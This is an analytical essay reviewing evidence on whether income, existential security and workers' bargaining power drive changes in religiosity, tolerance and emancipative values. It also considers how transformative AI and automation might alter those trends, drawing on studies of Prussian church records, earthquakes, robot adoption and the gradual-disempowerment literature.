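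*Not the Opium of the People* (Becker and Woessmann, 2013) uses yearly counts, made at the time by Protestant priests in Germany, of how many people took Holy Communion. Becker and Woessmann matched these counts to incomes in up to 175 Prussian counties, every five years from 1886 to 1911. They measured income by the pay of male elementary-school teachers, which came almost entirely from local funds and so roughly tracked local prosperity.

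Becker and Woessmann's study contradicts the view that growth caused secularisation, and it doesn't support the view that secularisation caused growth. In the 89 counties with data for both years, communions fell from 0.51 per Protestant in 1886 to 0.44 in 1911 while incomes rose, and richer counties had lower church attendance. But attendance did not fall faster in counties whose incomes grew faster. The relationship between income and attendance disappeared once Becker and Woessmann included county and year effects, and neither predicted later changes in the other.

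I would trust the Prussian records more than the reconstructed series, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. Real incomes grew by only about 0.8% a year, or roughly 22% over the whole period. Teachers' pay is an imperfect measure of income, and errors in it would make a real effect harder to see. The study also measures churchgoing among Protestants, who could stop taking communion without losing their faith.

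### How modernisation theorists can respond

Year effects remove any change that happens across a whole country at once. If Prussians became less religious because their country felt safer and more modern, people in slow-growing counties would have changed along with everyone else, and comparing counties would not detect the effect. Comparisons between countries have the same problem if growth changes opinion worldwide.

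Timing also makes the effect of prosperity hard to detect. Stolz attributes secularisation in Western countries mainly to cohort replacement. If prosperity affects people mostly while they are growing up, a boom in the 1950s has its full effect on average values only when the children of that decade have replaced their grandparents. A study that measures values five or ten years later will miss most of this effect. The delay is a weaker defence of the causal claim against the reconstructed series, which separates the generations and repeats the test for childhood, adolescence and early adulthood.

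Inglehart himself tied postmaterialist values to people's subjective sense of security, which depends on welfare institutions and how safe the society feels as well as on average income (Inglehart 2007). In *Development and Democracy* (2018), he blames the recent turn towards authoritarian politics in rich countries largely on rising inequality, since those countries are richer than ever. This emphasis on security fits the weak results for income, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because whenever growth fails to change values, someone can say that it failed to make people feel secure. To avoid this, researchers have to measure security separately from both income and values.

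Another version of the theory, from the economist Benjamin Friedman, concerns the speed of growth. He argues that people compare themselves less with their neighbours when their own incomes are rising, and so become more willing to support generous social policies. Davis and Knauss (2013) tested this with the World Values Survey and found support for a modified version. If Friedman is right, a society that AI had made immensely rich could still become less generous once growth stopped.

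### Other explanations

Education is the closest rival to the economic explanation, and the evidence on it is mixed. In Ruck and colleagues' data, university enrolment predicted later growth but not later secularisation. But Becker and Woessmann report that in a companion study of German cities before the First World War, church attendance fell as enrolment in advanced schools rose. The results may differ because the kind of schooling matters, or because the data on the German cities are better. Welzel and Inglehart count education among people's action resources, so their figure of 80% doesn't separate the effect of education from that of income.

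The spread of ideas between countries could also explain changes in values. Two patterns fit this explanation. Neighbouring countries have grown more similar since 1981, and democracy spread in bursts in the early 1920s, the late 1940s and the 1990s, when the international order changed but incomes didn't jump. But governments can adopt elections under foreign pressure much faster than people can change their convictions, so these bursts are better evidence about institutions than about values.

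Political institutions could in turn change values. Dahlum and Knutsen, in *Democracy by demand*, found that self-expression values did not make countries more likely to become or remain democratic, but that long experience of democracy seemed to strengthen those values. They suggest that people learn tolerance and trust by arguing, voting and organising alongside people unlike themselves. The share of Germans who thought most people could be trusted rose from 19% in 1959–60, about a decade after West Germany became a democracy, to 45% in 2013.

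Germany also became much richer over those years, so it fits the economic explanation equally well. Welzel and Inglehart report that democracy has no effect on values once they control for economic development. Dahlum and Knutsen's result is somewhat more convincing because they also follow the same countries over time, whereas Welzel and Inglehart only compare different countries.

The last rival explanation is that moral argument changes opinions, as reformers campaign and people hear their reasons or meet those affected. The best evidence is that values have changed unevenly. British attitudes to homosexuality changed enormously after 1981, while acceptance of suicide rose only modestly, although the same people lived through the same economic growth. Income alone can't explain that difference, but campaigns, new laws and more openly gay friends and relatives plausibly can. Reformers also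 succeeded long before modern prosperity. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when it was far poorer than the average country is today. But it was rich for its time, and prosperity may affect whether people listen to reformers.

These explanations make different predictions about a sharp change in income.

| Main cause of the trends | Incomes rise tenfold, nothing else changes | Incomes collapse, nothing else changes | What could break the trend |
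|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Values keep moving until the effect saturates | Values move back, perhaps over a generation | A large change in income |
| Education | Little change | Little change while schooling continues | Less schooling, or schooling with different aims |
| Spread of ideas | Little change | Little change while contact continues | Isolation, or different countries to imitate |
| Political institutions | Little change | Little change while democracy survives | Lasting authoritarian rule |
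| Moral argument | Depends on what reformers argue for | Depends on whether people still listen | More persuasive opponents |

A collapse in income can also close schools and bring down governments, so a fall in tolerance afterwards would not prove that income was the direct cause. Windfalls such as oil discoveries are more useful tests because they can raise income without changing how most people work or study.

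### What this means for AI

If income was an important cause of the changes in values, AI could break the trends by changing incomes, but the effect would differ between countries. Extra wealth might have little effect on values in rich democracies, which may already be close to saturation, but it could still change them in poor countries. If AI impoverished most people, the changes in values could reverse.

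If income never caused the trends in values, AI can't break those trends simply by making people richer or poorer. But the trends would then depend on schools, democratic governments, contact between countries and people's willingness to listen to reformers, and AI could change all of these too. For example, a government that used AI to suppress opposition might reverse the effect of democracy on values while incomes kept rising.

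Inglehart and Welzel's midpoint estimate was that material conditions account for about half of the differences in values between countries. Material conditions may explain less of the change in values over time, since studies that follow places over time mostly point to a smaller effect of income.

Material conditions together plausibly account for between about a tenth and three-fifths of the change in values, with perhaps a third as the best single guess. That guess is a judgement rather than a calculation. It is below Inglehart and Welzel's midpoint because shared history inflates comparisons between countries, and well above zero because the studies over time could easily miss slow or society-wide effects. Income alone probably accounts for less than a third, especially for religion, where both the Prussian records and the reconstructed series count against it. For moral universalism,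 the surveys are too poor to support any estimate.

Even if we knew exactly what share of a trend material causes explain, we would not know how much of the trend would survive without them. For example, if reformers can persuade only people who already feel secure, prosperity and moral argument are both necessary, and losing either could stop the trend completely.

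## Security: whether AI would make life feel safer or more precarious

*Existential security*, the sense that one can take one's survival for granted, depends partly on income, but also on peace, good health, reliable food and housing, and what happens to people who fall ill or lose their jobs. A nurse with a permanent contract and public health insurance may well feel more secure than a freelance programmer who earns three times as much but has neither.

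A country's income can also grow while many of its people become less secure. The American economy grew after 2000, but *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (Inglehart and Norris, 2017) reports that the life expectancy of middle-aged white Americans fell. The decline was mostly among people without a college education, and drugs, alcohol and suicide accounted for much of it.

Older theories of modernisation focused on what people learn, for instance from schools and science. Inglehart's *Evolutionary Modernization and Cultural Change* (2018) adds that development makes people feel safer, and that feeling safer directly changes their values.

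### From a secure childhood to a tolerant society

Inglehart's theory combines two hypotheses. According to the *scarcity hypothesis*, people give priority to whatever they lack. According to the *socialisation hypothesis*, they form their basic priorities while growing up and mostly keep them. Together these give a chain of cause and effect:

1. When survival is uncertain, it dominates people's plans. They see outsiders as competitors, close ranks behind strong leaders and insist on conformity.
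2. When survival is secure, people have more room for free choice and less reason to fear strangers.
3. People who grew up secure keep most of these priorities in later life, even through bad years.
4. A society's average values therefore change mainly as secure generations replace insecure ones, decades after conditions improve.

The scarcity hypothesis also implies a faster response, called a period effect. Suppose that 15% of people born in the 1920s and 35% of people born in the 1950s are postmaterialists. A recession might lower the figures to 10% and 30%, and a recovery might restore them. The 20-point gap between the generations, which drives cohort replacement, would stay the same.

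The six West European countries in Inglehart's 1971 forecast show both patterns. Researchers surveyed several hundred thousand people there, in almost every year from 1970 to 2008. Inglehart and Norris report that the whole population became more materialist between 1970 and 1980, in response to a major recession, and then less so as the economy recovered. The gaps between generations lasted throughout, so Inglehart concluded that people had not grown more materialist with age.

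This last inference assumes that the effects of ageing and current events didn't cancel out. A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, so no survey can fully separate the effects of ageing, current events and generation. If ageing had made people more materialist while current events made everyone less so, the lines could have looked just as flat. Inglehart's reading is simpler and probably right, but the data alone don't prove it.

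Postmaterialists also tend to view outsiders more favourably. Across the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Sweden, 70% of strict materialists wanted employers to favour people of their own nationality over immigrants when jobs were scarce, compared with 25% of strict postmaterialists. Materialists were also six times as likely to say they would not want foreigners as neighbours. Some of this difference may reflect schooling, since postmaterialists are better educated.

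### War, earthquakes and the Soviet collapse

Secure people differ from insecure people in many ways, so comparing them does not show that insecurity changes anyone's values. Wars and earthquakes come closer to an experiment, because they harm people largely at random.

Henrich, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *War increases religiosity*, studied 1,709 people in 71 villages in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan, roughly five to thirteen years after civil conflicts there. They asked each person what violence their household had experienced. People with above-average exposure were more likely to belong to a religious group, by 12 percentage points in Sierra Leone, 14 in Uganda and 41 in Tajikistan. The link held when comparing people from the same village, but it was much less consistent for secular groups such as sports teams and neighbourhood associations.

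Nobody had surveyed these people before the wars, so fighters may have targeted families who were already religious. But Henrich and colleagues found the same link among people who were under 19 when the conflict began, who were less likely to have been targeted for their standing in the community.

*Acts of God?* (Bentzen, 2018) followed about 240 districts across successive surveys of values and matched the surveys to earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more within 100 km of a district. After an earthquake, the average importance of God in people's lives rose by 7.6 points on a 100-point scale, relative to other districts in the same country. The effect faded after 9 to 12 years. Later earthquakes did not predict earlier religiosity, which suggests that religiosity was not already changing differently in the districts that were later hit.

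The size of this effect is uncertain. Only 39 of the 366 changes she compared followed an earthquake, and before any statistical adjustment the difference was only about 2 points. Some of the details are more informative than the headline figure:

- Her main analysis left out the districts that earthquakes hit directly. People nearby became more religious although most had probably lost nothing themselves.
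- The effect was absent in districts where earthquakes were frequent. In a separate comparison of places with different long-run risks, the risk of storms, which forecasters can predict, made no difference to religiosity.
- Churchgoing did not change, so people were probably looking for comfort rather than material help.

Surprise therefore seems to matter more than the average level of danger. People may get used to a known risk but still react strongly to a new one.

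Both studies measured religion. Neither tested whether danger makes people less tolerant of gay people or foreigners, so the best causal evidence for Inglehart's theory covers only one of the value trends.

The Soviet collapse is broader but much messier evidence. Daryani and colleagues note from Inglehart's earlier work that several successor states moved towards both survival values and traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s, as we would expect if the driver reversed. However, these countries also lost a state that had discouraged religion for decades, and some of the apparent religious revival may have been people finally admitting what they believed. The move towards survival values is harder to explain this way, but incomes, male life expectancy, public order and equality all deteriorated together, so nobody can tell from these countries which loss mattered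 most.

### The populist backlash

Inglehart and Norris rely mainly on elections for their evidence about tolerance. The Nazis won less than 3% of the German vote in 1928 and 44% in 1933, after the Depression began. The Danish People's Party, which campaigned against Muslim immigration, won 7% in 2004 and 27% in 2014, with the recession of 2007–09 in between. Both Danish results come from European Parliament elections, which voters often use to protest. The Depression also did not push every country the same way, since Americans responded with the New Deal.

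Norris and Inglehart report in *Cultural Backlash* that the average vote for authoritarian-populist parties across Europe has more than doubled since the 1960s. But voters' own finances explain little about who supports these parties. In European surveys covering 32 countries, employment status was the only one of five economic measures that predicted support, while all five cultural measures did, including hostility to immigration. Support was strongest among small business owners, and older people were much more likely to vote for these parties than young people, who were more often unemployed.

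Inglehart and Norris answer by distinguishing generational effects from period effects. Older people who grew up less secure dislike the cultural changes of the past fifty years, which explains who votes for populists. Populist parties are stronger than they were thirty years ago because growing insecurity has made the whole population somewhat more receptive to them.

The argument is coherent, but the second half is hard to test because immigration rose over the same years. Inglehart and Norris call their conclusion tentative because they lack the data to follow generations of voters. If insecurity had been growing since about 1980, the same generations should have become more materialist, but their own evidence shows no such shift up to 2008. The long recession that followed might have changed this, but that would mean the insecurity began much later than Inglehart and Norris suggest.

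### Robots, job prospects and votes

A person's current job or income may be the wrong measure of insecurity. For example, a 30-year-old might work as a security guard because robots already do the car factory job he would otherwise have had. A researcher who looked up how easily a machine could do a guard's work would miss this effect of automation on his life.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) dealt with this problem in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, a study of 13 West European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs people like the guard would probably have held before automation, then combined this with a score for how easily machines can do each job and with the pace of robot adoption in each country and year.

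People with more exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. Someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than someone at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers work. This is a large difference, since average support in the sample was only around 5%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, viewed their economic situation less favorably and were less satisfied with democracy.

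This is some of the best evidence that an economy can grow without making people more secure, because the economy gained while many workers' prospects got worse. Colantone points out that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, and that their profits could in principle pay for redistribution.

But people can change how they vote without changing their values. Anelli and colleagues found the link between exposure to automation and support for the radical right even among people with similar views on immigration and tradition, so some exposed voters probably switched parties without becoming less tolerant. Whether protest moves left or right may also depend on who organises it. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says he suspects anger about automation turned to the right partly because trade unions had declined.

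### Automation and religion

If automation makes people insecure, Inglehart's theory predicts that it should make them more religious. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite in five studies.

| Who took part | How the study measured automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 million people in 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Number of industrial robots | Religion's importance fell about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few |
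| Over 1 million people in 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in robots | Religion's importance fell about 3% per decade where growth was fast, with no clear change where it was slow |
| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in their jobs | Odds of believing in God 45% lower for each standard deviation of exposure |
| 238 employees of an Indonesian factory, over three weeks | Their own use of AI at work | More exposure predicted less religiosity, even allowing for earlier religiosity |
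| 1,400 people in an experiment | Reading about advances in AI or in other sciences | Reading about AI weakened religious conviction more |

Jackson and colleagues think people turn to religion partly for practical help, such as healing the sick, and need it less when machines seem able to do almost anything. In the experiment, participants associated AI less closely with the laws of nature than other sciences were. This explanation is about what people believe technology can do, and they may believe machines are that capable even while fearing for their jobs. The link across countries also held with controls for income.

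Some of the evidence is weak. Programmers in 2009 had little to do with AI, and people who choose programming may already be less religious. When the same New Zealanders were followed over several years, the odds ratio within each person was 0.98, where 1 would mean no link. The experiment measured only an immediate reaction to a few paragraphs. The studies are more convincing together than separately, but they don't show that automation caused much of the worldwide decline in religion.

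Under Inglehart's theory, insecurity should make people less tolerant and more religious. Automation so far seems to go with more votes for intolerant parties but less religion. This fits poorly with any theory in which tolerance and secularism rise and fall together.

### Whether robots make people less prejudiced

A threat from outside can also bring people together. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) proposes that robots make the differences between human groups look small, since all humans share flesh and blood. The paper reports six studies with 3,312 participants.

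In one study, some participants read that robots were taking more and more jobs, and others read that robots were a fad. Participants were then asked which of four groups they would not want as neighbours. Those who had read about robots taking jobs named an average of 0.38 groups, and those who had read that robots were a fad named 0.59. In another study, participants shared out bonuses averaging $100 in an imaginary community. White participants gave minority workers $4.37 less than white workers when all the workers were human, but only $1.50 less when some were robots.

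These effects are small, and some have more ordinary explanations. Participants who also rated a humanoid robot as a possible doctor, politician or spouse for their child rated human outsiders about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale, but the outsiders may just have looked better in comparison with a robot. In the fifth study, participants who wrote about the robot workforce identified with more human groups, but overall they were no less prejudiced than the others.

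*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants and comes to the opposite conclusion. In American and European surveys between 1986 and 2017, people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes to immigrants. In the paper's last experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, participants chose whom a company should lay off. Participants laid off a larger share of immigrants when the company was automating work than when it was restructuring departments.

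Jackson, Castelo and Gray were aware of the conflict. Their own survey data show high prejudice in the countries that automated fastest, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*. They suggest people blame other groups when automation is abstract and jobs disappear gradually, but feel solidarity when they can see robots replacing humans. The layoff experiment counts against this explanation, because the participants knew technology was replacing the workers and still treated immigrants worse.

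The surveys and election results deserve more weight than reactions to a short text about robots when predicting the effects of real job losses. But the experiments do show that hostility is not inevitable. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity* describes three more experiments, in which reading about the threat from robots led people to prefer stricter social hierarchies. The effect was weaker when society seemed able to manage robots well.

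### Safety, status or progress

These surveys all end by 2020, before the current generation of AI systems, and most concern factory robots. Industrial robots mostly harmed groups that were already less tolerant on average. But AI can increasingly do the work of lawyers, doctors and programmers, and postmaterialists are concentrated among educated people with secure jobs. We have little evidence on how the most tolerant part of the population would react to losing its own security. It might turn against outsiders or support redistribution, as many young and well-educated Americans did when they backed Bernie Sanders in 2016.

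AI could make life safer by curing common diseases and making food, energy and housing cheap. That would remove many of the dangers that have kept people insecure throughout history. As with income, the effect on values would probably be largest in poor countries, where many people still can't take survival for granted.

Inglehart warns, however, that AI left to market forces would send nearly all the gains to the very top, partly by weakening workers' bargaining power. As early signs, he and Norris cite stagnant American salaries at every level of education between 1991 and 2013, and the rise in chief executives' pay from 20 times the average worker's in 1965 to 354 times in 2012. AI can have caused very little of this, because it could do hardly any professional work at the time. The figures show that growth can bypass most workers, but they are poor evidence about what AI will do.

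Whether AI made people feel secure would depend on what they compare their lives with. Inglehart's core theory is about absolute safety, meaning whether people can count on surviving. But Inglehart and Norris also attribute insecurity to the falling relative position of less-educated workers. They note that a car was once a luxury and is now part of a minimal standard of living, and that the share of Americans calling themselves working class rose from 33% in 2000 to 48% in 2015.

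Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards matter most. In his account, people judge their lives against their own past and against the people around them. When most people are living better than they used to, they feel successful and find it easier to accept immigrants and equal rights for minorities. When living standards stagnate, they can feel successful only by doing better than someone else. Friedman accepts that the Depression is an exception, because Americans became more generous in some ways during the 1930s.

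The three theories give different forecasts for tolerance after transformative AI.

| What AI brings | If absolute safety matters most | If relative standing matters most | If rising living standards matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort for everyone, a few people vastly richer, growth continues | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Comfort for everyone, equal shares, growth has stopped | Rises | Little change | Falls |
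| National income soars, most people's earnings fall | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Comfort and growth, but a constant risk of AI-enabled attacks | Falls | Little change | Rises |

Inglehart and Friedman disagree most sharply about the second row. Children who grew up in a rich society that had stopped growing would be the most secure generation in history, so Inglehart's theory predicts that they would be very tolerant. But they would also be the first generation with no memory of life getting better, which is what worries Friedman.

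The evidence does not settle which theory is right. Bentzen's results favour absolute safety, since an earthquake in the next district doesn't lower anyone's status, but those results concern religion. Denmark is a problem for the theory of relative standing, because it is among the most equal countries in the world and still had a surge in support for an anti-immigrant party. The study of robots and voting fits all three theories, because exposed workers lost secure contracts, fell behind their neighbours and saw their prospects worsen. If relative standing matters most, no amount of wealth from AI could make everyone feel secure, because some people will always have less than others.

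All three theories agree on the third row, where most people lose ground while the economy booms. Governments could avoid that outcome by taxing and redistributing the gains, but they would have to act quickly. Fear of losing a job is a period effect and can change votes within a few years, while a safer childhood affects a society's average values only after the children grow up. Tolerance could therefore fall for the first decade or two even if AI eventually made life safer than ever, and forecasters could easily mistake that fall for a permanent reversal.

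A religious revival during those years is much less certain. War and earthquakes made people more religious, but exposure to automation seems to have made them slightly less so. A sudden catastrophe involving AI might make people more religious, while ordinary job losses to impressive machines might have a slight opposite effect.

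## Bargaining power: what changes if human work is no longer needed

A government that owned enough productive machines could feed, house and protect everyone, and its citizens might feel safer than anyone does today. But they would have little to bargain with if it later decided to stop. A person's *bargaining power* is what others would lose if she refused to cooperate. Nurses as a group have a lot of bargaining power because no hospital can run without them. Most adults' bargaining power comes largely from their work, and over the past century the same economic growth that made people safer also made their work more valuable. AI could make people safer while removing the need for their work.

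Welzel's theory of *human empowerment* is more relevant than Inglehart's theory to a world in which machines do the work, because it is mainly about what people are able to do rather than what they no longer have to fear.

### How resources turn into values

Welzel and Inglehart (2013), in *Evolution, Empowerment and Emancipation*, describe a sequence of four steps:

1. Technology that reaches most of the population gives ordinary people more action resources, whether material (income and tools), intellectual (schooling and information) or connective (contact with many other people).
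2. Freedoms become more useful. The right to live anywhere is worth little to a farmer who can't leave her only field, and a great deal to her granddaughter, who has a degree and some savings.
3. People value what is useful to them, so they adopt emancipative values.
4. They press for legal guarantees such as civil liberties and fair elections, and rulers find it more and more costly to refuse.

Welzel (2014) thinks evolution has given people a drive to progress from resources to values to guarantees whenever conditions allow. But he and Inglehart accept that outside shocks can reverse this progression at any point. Their theory implies that ordinary people would value freedoms less if those freedoms became less useful to them.

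Emancipative values include support for other people's freedoms, which may be of no direct use to oneself. Welzel and Inglehart explain this support by reciprocity. I am more willing to support your freedoms if you support mine, and you are more likely to support mine if you also have the means to use those freedoms. The surveys fit this explanation, because for each of money, education and access to information, the typical level in a person's country predicted their values better than how much more they had than their compatriots.

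Across countries, technological progress correlates at 0.81 with emancipative values, and those values correlate at 0.82 with civil and political rights. To find out which came first, Welzel and Inglehart compared about 70 countries decade by decade from the 1940s to the 1990s. Technological progress in one decade predicted more emancipative values in the next, and values predicted later rights. Values and rights did not predict later technological progress.

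However, Welzel and Inglehart again inferred people's values before 1981 from differences between age groups, which seems to have built a rising trend into their results. Taken literally, their formula implies that emancipative values would rise to about 0.7 even in a country with no modern technology and no rights, higher than any of their ten world regions had reached by the 1990s. We therefore can't use the formula to predict what would happen if ordinary people lost resources.

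### Which resources would survive

| Action resource | Measure for a country | Main source today | If machines do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Output per head | Wages | Output could soar, but people would receive money through investments or government payments |
| Intellectual | Average years of schooling | Schools and universities, which also train workers | AI tutors could make learning cheap, but governments and parents would have less reason to pay for long schooling |
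| Connective | Internet hosts per head | Communication networks | Contact could become easier, but whoever ran the AI systems could restrict it |

People would also have much more free time, which Welzel and Inglehart count among the benefits of technology. They think higher wages are only one of the ways technology empowers people. Measured by output per head and internet access, a population living after transformative AI could be the most empowered in history.

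But output per head would be a poor measure of what ordinary people had if a few owners received most of it. Widely shared resources seem to affect values most, and those could shrink even as output per head rose.

Action resources are supposed to widen what people can do at will, but a monthly payment that an official can stop does this less reliably than a skill that employers compete for. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud points out that people who can sell their labour can usually rebuild after losing all their money. If people could no longer sell their labour, those who lost their capital might never recover.

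Existing surveys can't easily separate having resources from controlling them, because most people who have plenty of resources also have work that others need. Oil states come closer to a test, because much of their money depends little on citizens' work.

### Why the powerful share power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a way of making promises credible. In their model, a rich elite rules, and the poor occasionally have a real chance of revolting. The elite would rather pay higher taxes than face a revolt, but the poor know that it could lower taxes again once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of higher taxes credible, because the elite can take the vote away only with broad consent or through a coup.

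Industrialisation made this bargain more attractive to elites. A car factory is much harder to divide among its workers than an estate among its tenants, and a manufacturer can threaten to build the next factory abroad. Owners also gain when taxes pay for schools that train their workers. Resisting reform became more dangerous because city workers could gather quickly, armies relied on conscripts, and a strike in one place could halt production elsewhere.

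Full automation would undo most of this. People without jobs can't strike, and governments that could fight with machines wouldn't need conscripts, who can refuse to serve. If machines could also break up protests, elites could refuse reform with little to fear. They would also have more to lose from elections, because most voters might depend on government payments and few would still believe that the rich had earned their money.

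This theory leaves out culture, and many historical cases don't fit it. The finding that growing richer did not make countries more democratic after 1960 counts against income as a cause, but it doesn't test bargaining power directly.

Inglehart and Norris give a similar account of economic equality. Early industrial employers exploited their workers ruthlessly. But factories and cities brought workers together, literacy connected them to national politics, and they eventually won welfare states through unions and the vote. In service economies, less-educated workers have lost much of this power. Inglehart and Norris expect "Artificial Intelligence Society" to extend the loss to almost everyone. They add that a digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so the best one tends to take the whole market.

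Inglehart did not think this outcome was inevitable. In slides from the same year, *Trump and the Xenophobic Populist Parties* (2017), he describes market forces moving towards an economy that needs no human workforce, but argues that a coalition of "the 99 percent" could redirect the gains. He and Norris note that the top tenth of Americans received almost half of all income in 2010, compared with 28% in Sweden, and they attribute much of the gap to politics. Between 1989 and 2014, public opinion shifted in favour of reducing inequality in 80% of the 65 countries they cite. Their hope depends on elections still working once most voters are no longer economically important.

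In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would keep their influence over governments if their work were no longer needed. They argue that people influence governments by voting, but also because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Competition between states and between companies would push each of them to replace people with AI, even if nobody intended to take power away from the public. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them.

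Duvenaud claims that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them and because free people produced more growth. He told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

Drago and Laine make a similar argument about money in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies that earned their revenue from AI would get little return from paying for education, salaries or unemployment benefits, and would therefore stop. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some resource-rich states to neglect their citizens.

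Being needed has not always protected people. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers and forced them to work. Employers and governments have more reason to grant freedom when they need work that is hard to extract by force, such as research or the repair of complicated machines. Duvenaud's emphasis on growth suggests he has this kind of work in mind.

Rich democracies also treat pensioners fairly well, even though few employers need them. Pensioners can vote, many have relatives who work, and younger workers expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, the vote would be the only one of these protections left.

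### The missing steps

All these arguments predict that ordinary people would lose income, rights or influence. Most of them don't predict that people would also stop caring about freedom or equality, and people can still want elections after losing them.

For lost bargaining power to change values, several things would have to happen in turn:

1. Human work loses most of its economic importance.
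2. People lose influence over governments and owners as a result.
3. Governments or owners use their greater power to cut ordinary people's resources or freedoms.
4. People respond by valuing freedom, equality or the interests of strangers less.

Even if each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be only about 24%.

### Whether human work would lose its importance

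Economists often reply that people would keep their jobs because of *comparative advantage*. Even if an AI system did everything better than people, it could not do everything at once, so leaving some tasks to people might still be worthwhile.

Suppose an AI system can do in six minutes a task that takes a person an hour, and that its time is worth $500 an hour in its best other use. Hiring the person for an hour frees six minutes of the system's time, worth $50, so an employer could pay her up to $50 an hour. If the system's time became worth $5,000 an hour, she could earn up to $500 an hour, so better AI can raise human wages. But if companies ran so many copies that an extra hour of the system's time was worth only $5, she could earn at most 50 cents an hour.

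Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), state these conditions more generally. Wages hold up as long as AI has plenty of valuable work to do and doesn't compete with people for the resources they need to live. Some customers may also prefer human service, especially as they get richer. But Goldstein and Salib accept that communicating with people could become more effort than it is worth for AI systems.

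Duvenaud makes the same point by comparing human workers to 12-year-olds, whom few firms would want to hire even for a dollar an hour. In the first version of the example, if the system had to spend five minutes checking the person's work, hiring her would save it only one minute, worth about $8.

Comparative advantage would protect people's incomes better than their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American output for more than a century. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger while total wages doubled, their share would fall to 1.2%. Workers would earn twice as much, but a general strike might reduce output by only about 1%, whereas today it would stop most of the economy. Workers would keep much leverage only if machines still depended on people for some essential task.

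There is little sign of such a change so far. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that companies will first freeze entry-level hiring and then lay off people at higher and higher levels. There is some evidence of weaker entry-level hiring. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers, but they did not find that AI had displaced workers widely. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that French firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in total headcount.

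Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had greatly reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible for the decline. These studies are compatible with either the start of a much larger change or a limited disruption of early careers. They measure jobs and hiring, so they provide little evidence about whether existing workers are losing leverage.

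### Whether voters would lose their influence

Goldstein and Salib think the case for markets and democracy would mostly still hold after transformative AI. They expect voters who lose their jobs to demand redistribution, and to succeed because nearly everyone would be affected. The payments would give people money to spend, so companies would keep producing what people wanted even if machines did most of the work.

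They also reject the comparison with oil states. The original research on those states concerned income from abroad, which a government could collect with help from only a few citizens. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production.

This reply works best if many people own AI. If a handful of companies owned it, the government would depend on them rather than on the public. Goldstein and Salib answer that politicians in a democracy need the support of about half the voters, too many to buy off with private favours. They argue that even if one company owned all the AI labour, voters could elect a government to tax, regulate or expropriate it.

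But that assumes voters could still make the government obey them. Inglehart and Norris cite the political scientist Martin Gilens, who concluded that most Americans' preferences have essentially no effect on policy under most circumstances, because the government responds to the richest tenth. If he is right, the vote is already a weak protection in the United States, even though the economy still needs most people's work.

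Redistribution could also leave people more dependent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that paid most people's incomes would gain economic leverage over them. Duvenaud adds that today's coup leaders have to win over many commanders and soldiers, any of whom might refuse. With a robot army, coup leaders might need only the few people who control it.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might come into conflict with rulers, and that cheap, powerful weapons could make ordinary citizens more threatening. Either might restrain a dictator, but both would be dangerous in other ways. It would be safer for voters, while governments still need them, to secure broad ownership of AI, legal rights to income and shared control of automated forces. People would keep much less influence in a country that automated its army before settling who received the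 income from AI than in one that did the reverse.

### Whether people would stop valuing freedom

Goldstein and Salib's optimism is also more about institutions than values. They argue that markets can raise welfare even when participants are selfish, so markets and democracy might survive a large change in values.

The evidence on whether losing rights changes values is mixed. Welzel and Inglehart estimate that emancipative values grew for decades in the more western communist countries while Soviet power kept their governments authoritarian. Rights expanded rapidly when Soviet control ended. In their wider comparison, rights had no detectable effect on later values. Dahlum and Knutsen, however, found that long experience of democracy strengthened self-expression values. A new dictatorship might therefore change values slowly, if at all, as long as people kept their schooling, incomes and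 contacts.

It is also not clear that freedom would become less useful to people without jobs. Free speech may be especially valuable to someone with a grievance and no other leverage. Being able to choose whom to live with and what to believe would matter at least as much to people with more free time. Only two of the twelve questions in Welzel's index directly concern jobs: whether men have more right to them when they are scarce, and whether people should have more say at work. If hardly anyone worked, the answers to these two questions would mean little, so a change in the index might not reflect a real change in values.

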